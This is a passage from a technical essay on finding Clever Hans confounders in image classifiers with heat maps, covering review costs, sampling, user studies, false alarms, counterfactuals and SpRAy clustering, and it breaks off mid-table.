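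Mean US pay in May 2025 was $183.43 an hour for radiologists and $155.55 for dermatologists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). At 45 seconds per map, each review costs $2.29 for a radiologist and $1.94 for a dermatologist, around 20 times the crowd rate.

Radiologists' reading times for ordinary chest X-rays provide a check on the 45 seconds. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists averaged 14.8 seconds per image without AI assistance, from opening the image to transcribing it. The 111 radiologists in *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* took 3,279 seconds to read 50 images without assistance, or about 66 seconds per image, but they were taking part in a competition, and neither group was judging heat maps.

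The table shows what these review times cost at a radiologist's pay. The last column is for the 112,120 NIH radiographs from which DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images.

| Time per map | 299 maps | 2,995 maps | 112,120 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 s | 1.2 hours, $225 | 12 hours, $2,260 | 461 hours, $84,500 |
| 45 s | 3.7 hours, $686 | 37 hours, $6,870 | 1,402 hours, $257,000 |
| 66 s | 5.4 hours, $1,000 | 55 hours, $10,000 | 2,040 hours, $375,000 |

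A diagnostic model often has only two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia. Sampling for artifacts at 1% prevalence would then cost less than $2,000 in wages even at the slowest rate, which seems affordable for a medical product. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when the artifact is rarer or when someone has to label every image, perhaps so developers can measure group accuracy or retrain the model. On top of wages, a hospital also pays for benefits and loses the radiologist's time with patients.

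### What the computer costs

Computing the maps usually takes far less time than looking at them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared the speed of three methods on a GPU. For the VGG-16 network, LRP produced 204 maps per second and integrated gradients produced 5.8. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes, produced 2.4. At LRP's speed, one GPU could map all 1.28 million ImageNet training images in less than two hours. A person reviewing each map for 45 seconds would need about 9,000 times as long.

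The differences come from how many times each method runs the network. LRP needs one forward pass to obtain the score and one backward pass to distribute it. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), LRP takes no more than ten times the original computation. Integrated gradients repeats the gradient calculation at every step along its path, and occlusion reruns the network for every patch.

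| Method and setting | Seconds per map | GPU time for 1.28 million maps |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, VGG-16 | 0.005 | 1.7 hours |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.05 | 19 hours |
| Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 0.17 | 61 hours |
| Integrated gradients with 200 steps, ResNet101 | 0.32 | 113 hours |
| Occlusion, VGG-16 | 0.42 | 148 hours |
| LRP, slower implementation | about 1 | 356 hours |
| RISE, VGG-16 | 22 | 7,670 hours |
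| Extremal perturbations, VGG-16 | 102 | 36,300 hours |

These measurements come from different hardware, so the table shows orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The 200-step figure is based on *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), which measured 1.586 milliseconds per step on an Nvidia A100. At that speed, computing all the ImageNet maps would cost as much as the $128,000 crowd review only if GPU time cost over $1,100 an hour. Even the slower LRP implementation, which *From Classification to Segmentation with Explainable AI* (2023) timed on an older graphics card, would finish in about 15 days.

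Computing a heat map can take longer than viewing it. RISE hides many random parts of each image, and extremal perturbations searches for the region that best preserves the prediction. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports that 210 images took Grad-CAM 11 seconds, RISE an hour and a quarter, and extremal perturbations almost six hours. Extremal perturbations therefore took 102 seconds per image, compared with the assumed 45 seconds for a person to view the map. However, GPUs can compute maps in parallel and overnight.

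The method that computes heat maps fastest doesn't necessarily minimize the total time for computing and reviewing them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* uses the compressed file size of a heat map as a rough measure of how much a person has to take in. For VGG-16, the average sizes were 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for integrated gradients, whose maps the paper describes as overwhelming. Occlusion takes about 0.4 seconds longer than LRP to compute a map, so it would take less time overall if its simpler maps saved the reviewer even half a second each. But a coarse map can hide a small artifact, such as the 25-pixel square that Hägele and colleagues planted in tissue images.

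### Why averaging the maps does not help

Since computing maps is so cheap, an obvious shortcut is to compute all of them and show the reviewer only their average. The average relevance at pixel position $q$ over $N$ images is

$$\bar{R}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_q^{(n)}$$

where $R_q^{(n)}$ is the relevance at that position in image $n$. The trouble is that a position means something different in each photograph. The pixel that shows a sail in one image shows sky in the next, which is why the average map for ships in the study by Lapuschkin and colleagues marked only the middle of the picture.

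An artifact stays visible in an averaged heat map only if it is common and always in about the same place. In the horse detector from the linear example, a source tag contributes 2.0 and a fairly clear horse contributes 0.8. If the horse is equally likely to be in any of 20 positions, its average relevance at each is 0.8/20, or 0.04.

| Source tag | Average relevance where the tag appears | Average relevance of the horse at each position |
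|---|---|---|
| In 20% of images, always in one corner | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| In 1% of images, always in one corner | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| In 20% of images, in any of 20 positions | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The PASCAL VOC tag resembles the case in the top row, and its corner stood out in the average map. If the tag were rarer or moved around, its average would be lower than the horse's and a reviewer would have no reason to notice it, even though it would still contribute more than the horse in every image that contains it.

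Averages also lose information that the reviewer needs later. An average relevance of 0.4 in a corner could come from 2.0 in a fifth of the images and zero in the rest, or from 0.4 in all of them. Positive and negative relevance can also cancel. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on portraits with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling people. In its heat maps, a bold watermark counted towards "smiling" but against "not smiling", so an average over both classes could make the watermark look unimportant. Averaging absolute values prevents this but doesn't solve the problem of position.

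Tables of data are easier to pool because their columns line up. If a model predicts the strength of concrete, the column for age means the same thing for every sample. An analyst can therefore add up the relevance of a group of features $\mathcal{I}$ over a group of samples $\mathcal{G}$:

$$R_{\mathcal{I},\mathcal{G}} = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_{i,n}$$

Here $R_{i,n}$ is the relevance of feature $i$ for sample $n$. When the attribution method conserves relevance, the pooled values still add up to the model's total output over all samples. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* pooled relevance this way for a dataset on the strength of concrete, dividing the samples into three groups of similar mixtures and the features into age and composition. Age mostly lowered the predicted strength, while composition raised it in one group. An average over the whole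 dataset could have hidden that group's result, so even tabular data need sensible grouping.

Averaging heat maps also works for some images that line up well enough. It worked for the breast tissue images of Hägele and colleagues because the labelled cell was always in the centre. For ordinary photographs, someone would first have to mark the equivalent regions in every image by hand.

### When fewer maps are enough

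The numbers in the sampling table apply to maps drawn at random. A selection rule that raises the share of affected images in the sample can reduce these numbers considerably. If it raises that share from 1% to 20%, the reviewer needs 14 maps instead of 299.

The model's own scores offer one such rule. An artifact that counts as evidence for a class raises the score of the images that contain it, so those images may be over-represented among the highest scores. For example, suppose the artifact is in 1% of the class and half of the affected images are in the top-scoring 5%. The share of affected images in that top group is then

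$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.05} = 0.10$$

and 29 maps from the group are enough. The benefit depends entirely on the assumption that half of them are there. Because Clever Hans artifacts usually have only a weak influence, the scores may separate the affected images poorly.

If records show which source each image came from, a reviewer may need fewer maps than random sampling requires. Suppose a class combines equal numbers of images from 20 hospitals, and one hospital stamps a marker on all of its images. The marker appears in 5% of the class, so a reviewer sampling at random needs 59 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it, but 20 maps, one from each hospital, are certain to include it. If the reviewer instead opens the first 59 files in a folder and they all come from the same hospital, the reviewer learns little more about the other hospitals than from a single file.

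Reviewers need fewer maps in total to find artifacts that affect many classes. If the model relies on the same watermark in 1% of the images of every class, a reviewer who views 299 maps drawn from the whole dataset has a 95% chance of seeing it, however many classes there are.

Once a reviewer has found some examples, the computer can look for more. Pahde and colleagues start with a small set of affected images and compute a concept activation vector for the artifact. They then give every other image a bias score:

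$$s_{\text{bias}} = \mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ contains the network's activations for image $x$ at one layer, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the artifact's direction at that layer. Annotators inspect the highest-scoring images first, correct the labels, and recompute the direction. The ranking turned up images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing artifact labels had missed. The choice of layer matters, because directions from early layers failed to detect pacemakers. The ranking also reduces only the work of finding further examples, since somebody has to recognise the artifact before the computer can rank images by it.

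## What reviewers miss and what heat maps cannot show

The sampling formula assumes that the heat maps of affected images show the artifact and that the reviewer recognises it at least some of the time. If either assumption fails, reviewing more maps doesn't help. A reviewer may see the evidence without understanding it, or suspect a feature that the model ignores. Some confounders, such as blur or object size, also leave nothing in a map that a person could point to.

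### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known evidence that explanations help people find confounders comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. All the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and none of the husky pictures did. On 60 other images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

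The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

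| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Almost all the students found the confounder after seeing ten explanations, but the task was easier than most audits. Snow appeared in half of the ten images, both errors were consistent with a reliance on snow, and 12 students had thought of it before seeing any explanations. No control group looked at the plain images twice, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. Ribeiro and colleagues also call the sample small.

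Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with separate groups of 30 crowd workers. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers on new images without maps. One control group saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the model. A group's utility score is its accuracy over three sessions, relative to that of people who saw no maps.

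| Map shown during training | Accuracy in last session, husky and wolf | Utility, husky and wolf | Utility, ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 1.34 | 0.90 |

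SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. The unrelated maps didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the model. Grad-CAM worked best, perhaps because its coarse maps are enough for a background that fills much of the image. That ranking may not hold for a small source tag.

For the last column, the images came from ImageNet, and the model had misclassified half of them. No kind of map helped people predict the model's answers. Heat maps can teach people a simple rule about the background, but they may not explain every fault.

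People may also find explanations of text easier to use, because a word such as "Posting" is easy to judge, while they still have to interpret a bright corner in an image. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers without machine learning training marked words that the newsgroup classifier shouldn't use. Each round took them 3.6 minutes on average, and three rounds produced a classifier that did much better on religious websites.

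### Searching for an unknown artifact

In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is an artifact or what it looks like. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three tasks: estimating bone age from hand radiographs, grading arthritis in knee radiographs and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task, they added an artifact, either a tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class.

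To confirm that a model relied on the artifact, they computed a spurious score:

$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{art}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the artifact, $x_{\text{art}}$ is the same image with the artifact added, $f$ gives the predicted class, and $j$ is the class that carried the artifact in training. The score is the share of images whose predicted class switches to $j$ when the artifact is added. This repeats the insertion version of the intervention test over many images. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

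They then compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two pictures look. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They defined three measures:

- The known signal measure (K-SSD) compares the faulty model's map of an image that contains the artifact with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high value is good.
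- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the faulty and sound models' maps of images without the artifact. A high value means that clean images give the reviewer no warning.
- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps of images with the artifact. A high value means that the sound model's maps look like the faulty one's.

| SmoothGrad on bone age | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
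| K-SSD | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| CCM | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| FAM | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well but largely failed to mark the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of clean images don't reveal reliance on an unknown tag. They are probably right, but the CCM value of 0.39 is weak support. By their own scale, the two models' maps looked rather different, which should have been a warning. However, a reviewer normally has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with. Two sound models might also produce maps that differ this much, but the comparison doesn't include such a pair.

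Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these measures for lacking a baseline. In their test on simple shapes, heat maps of random noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, close to the 1.000 of ideal maps. A high similarity score alone therefore doesn't show that a map contains useful information.

### What 200 participants noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog breed classifiers. About half were machine learning researchers, practitioners or people who knew the field well, and the rest had little or no familiarity with it. The researchers randomly split participants into two groups and warned only one group about possible artifacts. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

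Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with asterisks for results the paper marks as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
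|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Among participants without a warning, those with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model 3, while those without explanations rated it 4, and the paper marks the SmoothGrad result as significant. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants without a warning. That holds if an effective method must lead people to reject the faulty model, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but not if lowering its rating is enough. The SmoothGrad group rated the sound model 4, so the maps didn't just make people more cautious about every model. The influential training images may have, because the group that saw them rated both models 3.

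A doubtful rating could be enough in practice. A reviewer doesn't have to reject a model because of its heat maps, only become suspicious enough to run an intervention test. The drop from 4 to 3 is weak evidence that the maps help with this.

There are also reasons to be cautious about that drop. Participants had to explain their ratings, but the published results don't include a count of how many named the artifact, and someone who feels uneasy about a model without knowing why has no hypothesis to test. If people had seen the artifact and only needed to be told that it mattered, one would expect the warning to lower the SmoothGrad group's rating of the faulty model, but it didn't. Among people who received the warning but no explanations, the faulty model's median rating was higher than the sound model's, also by one point, so a one-point difference between medians may not mean much.

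The study therefore shows that SmoothGrad maps didn't lead people to reject a faulty model, with or without a warning. It doesn't show that the maps had no effect, and it doesn't contradict the husky experiment, in which students saw two revealing errors and were asked directly how the classifier worked.

### Information that people cannot see

Heat maps can contain evidence that a person doesn't notice. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that relied on an artifact and 100 that didn't. They used heat maps from 70 models of each kind to train a second classifier to tell, from a single map, whether the model that produced it relied on the artifact. They then tested the classifier on maps from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

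On one set of simple shapes, the second classifier was right for 80% of maps when the artifact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe, and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. On another set, it often reached 100% accuracy. Cardozo and colleagues report that it succeeded there even with clean images from unaffected classes, whose maps showed nothing a person could use.

So a reviewer can fail even when the map contains the answer, and looking longer may not help. But the second classifier can't replace the reviewer, because it learned from models with a known artifact, and an auditor who could train 100 such models would already know what to look for.

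Reviewers may also reject a correct map because it isn't what they expected. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of X-rays in which every tumour image has a small cross at the bottom. If the model relies on the cross, a map that marks the cross is correct, but a user who expects to see the tumour marked may call it a bad map.

When a study asks people how much they like or trust an explanation, a high rating isn't necessarily a sign of a useful map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether a map gave sufficient information and whether they trusted the classification. A map that correctly shows the model relying on a watermark should lower their trust in the classification.

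Other recent studies tested whether people understood the explanations. The 58 participants in *ConEx* (2026) matched a highlighted concept with one of five candidates and described the concepts in a word or two. *DEXTER* (2025) asked 100 crowd workers how well generated images agreed with the regions a classifier used. These skills are useful for an audit, but none of the three tasks required people to find a confounder they had not been told about. The 2022 study is still the most direct test of that ability of the experiments described here.

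### False alarms

A heat map can also highlight a tag that the model doesn't rely on. Adebayo and colleagues compared sound models' maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For the dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.76 for the sound models and 0.71 for the faulty one, so the maps didn't help show which model relied on the tag.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this more systematically using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark; in the balanced version, half of each class did; and in the third, no image did. They trained 25 networks on each version and measured their AUC on all three kinds of test images.

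| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

In the first row, the networks trained on confounded images did much worse when the watermark no longer predicted the class, which shows that they relied on it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

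Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, and measured the relative importance of the watermark:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean absolute relevance in the watermark area}}{\text{mean absolute relevance in the whole image}}$$

The value was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, regardless of which version of the data the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation. When the researchers compared only the confounded and balanced networks, the difference in training explained at most 3%. A reviewer who saw a bright watermark in one of these maps would have learned very little about whether the network used it to recognise dogs.

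Attribution depends on pixel values. In the LRP formula, an input with zero activation receives no relevance, so a bright watermark can receive more relevance than a dark background just because its pixel values are higher. Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, but with one version of LRP the watermark now received less relevance than the same area without a watermark. The other version still gave the watermark more, which suggests that this version responds to edges.

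A model can also use a watermark to cancel out the watermark's own effect. Suppose a detector looks at two areas, one with the dog and one with plain background, and the watermark makes both brighter by 3. The detector subtracts the second area from the first:

| | Weight | Value with watermark | Contribution | Value without watermark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog area | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
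| Background area | −1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1 | | 1 |

The background area contributes −3, which is large compared with the score of 1, so the watermark would stand out in a heat map. Yet removing the watermark doesn't change the score. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the class but helps the model use another feature. An intervention test would show that the detector doesn't rely on the watermark, and changing the detector to ignore the background area would make it worse.

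Clark and colleagues question whether heat maps reveal what a model has learned at all, citing the source tag on horses as an example. Their results are a strong reason not to treat a bright watermark as proof that a model relies on it, but three qualifications apply. First, they used absolute values, which discard the difference between evidence for and against a class. Second, they tested only one type of network and used each heat-map method's default settings. Third, the networks that had never seen a watermark still reacted to it, with their AUC falling from 0.898 to 0.847 on the confounded images, so a map that marks the watermark for those networks isn't entirely wrong.

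Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the source tag case by editing the images, so it also doesn't depend on heat maps alone. Its heat maps did distinguish the classifier that used the tag from the neural network that largely ignored it.

False alarms mainly add to the work of confirming a suspicion. Suppose a dataset contains 40 visible artifacts, and the model relies on four of them. If the maps highlight those four and half of the others, the reviewer has 22 suspects, 18 of them false. Counting how often each artifact appears in each class would rule out some of these with little effort, including a watermark like the one in the balanced data. The rest need an intervention test.

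### Confounders without a location

Heat maps work best when the confounder occupies particular pixels, but a colour cast or a difference in exposure affects the whole image. Delzer and Bender list colour casts among the simple signals that networks often learn instead of the object.

Take a classifier that has learned only that photographs of one class are brighter. Its score is a weight $w$ times the average brightness of $N$ pixels, and the relevance of each pixel follows directly:

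$$f(x) = \frac{w}{N}\sum_p x_p \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad R_p = \frac{w\,x_p}{N}$$

The heat map is a scaled copy of the photograph. If the picture shows a white horse in a dark field, the horse is the brightest part of the map, and a reviewer would conclude that the classifier had detected the horse. The attribution is correct for every pixel, but it can't show that the classifier used only the average pixel value.

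Clark and colleagues tried something similar with real networks. They sorted photographs into animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on these had an AUC of 0.968 on similar test images, but only 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class. They then separated each image into hue, lightness and saturation, and measured what share of the importance each of five methods assigned to lightness. For four of the methods, that share depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on whether the network had learned to use lightness.

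Blur is also hard to identify from a heat map. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it affected only the background, so an ideal map could have marked that area. The four methods they tested scored 0.13 to 0.35 on K-SSD for blur, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. (An appendix table gives much higher scores for a blur model under a label the paper doesn't define, so the exact gap is uncertain.) Even a perfect map would show only that the background mattered, and the reviewer would still have to work out that the model relied on its sharpness.

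An object's size is an even harder confounder to spot in a heat map, because the pixels marked as relevant are the ones that should matter. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, with a network that detected and classified ovarian follicles in rat tissue and had high test accuracy on a dataset of 1,600 follicles. The researchers expected LRP maps to mark the cell layers around each follicle, which are the valid criterion.

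The maps didn't show this, which suggested that the network was doing something else, but they didn't reveal what. Relevance on the edge of a follicle could mean that the network was counting layers or measuring the follicle's roundness or diameter. More maps of the same kind would have been just as ambiguous. The researchers identified size as the confounder only after they used counterfactual images.

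### Artifacts that are absent from the image

An artifact can influence a prediction by being absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep as cows in the test images, which were left unchanged.

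The researchers computed a Grad-CAM map for one of these errors. It mainly marked the sheep, which looks like a reasonable basis for a decision even though the answer was wrong. The error was caused by a missing square, which the map could not mark because it wasn't in the picture.

The experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that maps don't usually highlight the empty corner, although they could, since the lack of a square is also informative. Their watermark was always in the same position, so for the confounded networks its absence was evidence for "cat". But in images without a watermark, that area received only about average relevance.

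Sampling more test images can't solve this problem, because the artifact's prevalence among them is zero. Bacha and George instead traced the error back to the training data. Their method first looks for training images that would change the network in a similar way to the test image:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

$L$ is the network's error on an image with its correct label, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction of parameter change that increases that error. If $S$ is close to 1, training on one image also reduces the error on the other. The method then computes how sensitive $S$ is to each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a heat map. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heat maps highlighted the square.

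The reviewer now has to look at several training images for every test image, and the computer has to compare each test image with the whole training set. Ordinary heat maps of training images might have been enough here, because the square appeared throughout the training data for sheep. The precaution that takes the least work is therefore to include training images in the sample as well as test images. This requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

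### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual is a version of an image changed so that the model gives a different answer. It shows what would have to be different, which a heat map can't do because it only shows where the evidence is. If a network relies on size, the counterfactual of a small follicle can be a larger one with the same single layer of cells. A pathologist would recognise that the difference in size is not a valid reason to change the diagnosis.

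Changing the pixels directly doesn't work well, because tiny changes that people can't see are often enough to fool a network. Bender and colleagues therefore used a generative model, a network $g$ that turns a compact code $z$ into a realistic image. They started from the code of the original image and repeatedly adjusted it:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\frac{\partial f_{c'}(g(z))}{\partial z}$$

Here $f_{c'}$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The search stopped when $f_{c'}$ reached 0.8. Since every step passes through the generative model, the changes tend to be visible and realistic.

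Counterfactuals can also reveal an artifact that isn't in the original image. The linear horse detector from earlier outputs "horse" when the score is above 1. Suppose an image has a horse shape value of 0.2, with no fence and no source tag. Its score is 0.2, which is 0.8 short of the threshold.

| Feature to change | Weight | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Horse shape | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fence | 0.5 | 1.6 |
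| Source tag | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The smallest change to a single feature is to add a faint source tag. An ordinary heat map of this image would not show the tag, but the counterfactual image would. This works only if the generative model can produce a tag, which it may not have learned to do if tags were rare in its training data.

The follicle study is good evidence that counterfactuals can show something that LRP maps leave ambiguous, but it didn't compare the two methods on the same model. The LRP maps explained the original detector, while the counterfactuals explained a new classifier trained on masked images. The researchers had blacked out everything outside a circle around each follicle to make the counterfactuals easier to generate. The mask may also have made size easier to learn, because the width of the black border could reveal the size of the follicle.

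Other evidence is mixed. Colin and colleagues describe a study with artificial images in which neither counterfactuals nor concept-based explanations helped people identify the features that biased a model. Delzer and Bender found that a counterfactual method corrected models most consistently, but correcting a confounder is a different task from noticing it. A counterfactual, like any edited image, may also change several things at once, and the reviewer then has to find out which mattered.

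Counterfactuals also take a lot of work. Someone has to train a generative model for the dataset and run a search for every image. The reviewer then compares two pictures instead of reading one map. Bender and colleagues call this precise but time-consuming, especially when it requires an expert. If each pair takes 45 seconds, the time assumed earlier for a heat map, reviewing all 1,600 follicles would take 20 hours and cost about $3,700 at a radiologist's pay. Their correction procedure goes through the whole dataset in every round, so that time and cost would recur.

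Detecting the confounder should take much less work than correcting it. The sampling formula still applies, but $p$ is now the share of counterfactuals that change the confounder. If a fifth of them visibly changed the follicle's size, a reviewer who looked at 14 pairs would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such change. Bender and colleagues also propose grouping similar changes so that an expert can judge many pairs together.

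### Separate maps for separate concepts

An ordinary heat map adds up everything the network used. Concept relevance propagation, which Delzer and Bender list among the main attribution methods, can divide it into parts. It follows the LRP procedure but passes back only the relevance of a chosen part of the network, such as one channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. For a channel $c$, the first step back is

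$$R_i^{(c)} = \sum_{j \in c} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

This is the earlier propagation formula with the sum restricted to neurons in that channel. Adding the results for all channels gives the ordinary relevance. For a photograph of a horse with a source tag, one channel's map might mark only the tag, which would be easier to notice than a faint corner in a map dominated by the horse.

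Separate maps help less with size, because a channel that responds to large follicles would still mark their edges. The reviewer would have to compare several images that activate the channel and notice that all the follicles are large. *FaCT* (2025) used this kind of display in a survey with 38 complete responses. Each of the 46 questions showed the ten images with the highest activation for a concept, either with or without heat maps, for a total of 460 images per participant.

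TCAV tests concepts that the analyst names in advance. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, it detected the tag and the stripes but had trouble detecting blur, even when they tested for it explicitly. They also tried to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The tag was a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the approach was ineffective for stripes and blur.

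Dividing each heat map by channel also gives reviewers more maps to check. A layer with 512 channels produces 512 maps for each image. Even if a reviewer opens only the five with the most relevance, a sample of 299 images means 1,495 maps to review. At 45 seconds each, that takes almost 19 hours, compared with less than four for one map per image.

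## Clustering heat maps so that fewer need review

A random sample of heat maps contains many near-duplicates. If 90% of the maps for a class mark a horse and its rider, the reviewer spends most of the time seeing the same thing. A computer can group similar maps first, so the reviewer only has to look at a few from each group.

### Choosing explanations for coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a selection method of this sort, called submodular pick, together with LIME. The reviewer first decides how many explanations to read. The algorithm then chooses that many, so that together they cover as many important features as possible. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$, the feature's importance across the dataset is

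$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

and the value of a selection $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V: W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j$$

Comparing every possible selection would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that increases $c(V)$ most. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. For example, take six explanations from a horse detector:

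| Explanation | Horse shape | Rider | Fence | Source tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| D and E (each) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The algorithm starts with A, which covers features with a total importance of 3.5. B and C would add no new features, so it picks D to cover the fence and then F to cover the tag. These three explanations cover all four features, whereas three chosen at random would include F only half the time. A reviewer who could check only two explanations would miss the tag, because features that matter in few samples have low importance and the algorithm covers them late.

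Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers were right 89% of the time with explanations chosen this way and 75% of the time with explanations picked at random.

The method needs features that mean the same thing in every sample, as words do. Image patches don't, and neither do the pixels in an averaged heat map. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left this for future work.

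### How SpRAy groups the maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, compares whole heat maps instead of named features. It clusters the maps of one class so that a person can review groups instead of single maps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each, which reduces a map to 400 numbers. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
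3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it. They set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for a class of 1,300.
4. Turn the network of links into a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Sort the eigenvalues and look for an eigengap, a sudden jump from one to the next. Its position suggests how many clusters there are.
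6. Assign the maps to clusters with a standard algorithm, using the eigenvectors as coordinates, and show a person examples from each cluster.

The Laplacian is $L = D - W$. The entry $w_{ij}$ of $W$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. To see what its eigenvalues have to do with clusters, give every map $i$ a number $v_i$. Then

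$$v^{\top} L v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so there are two independent solutions and therefore two zero eigenvalues. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of unconnected groups.

Suppose three maps that mark a horse are all linked to each other, and two maps that mark a source tag are also linked:

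| Links between the two groups | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
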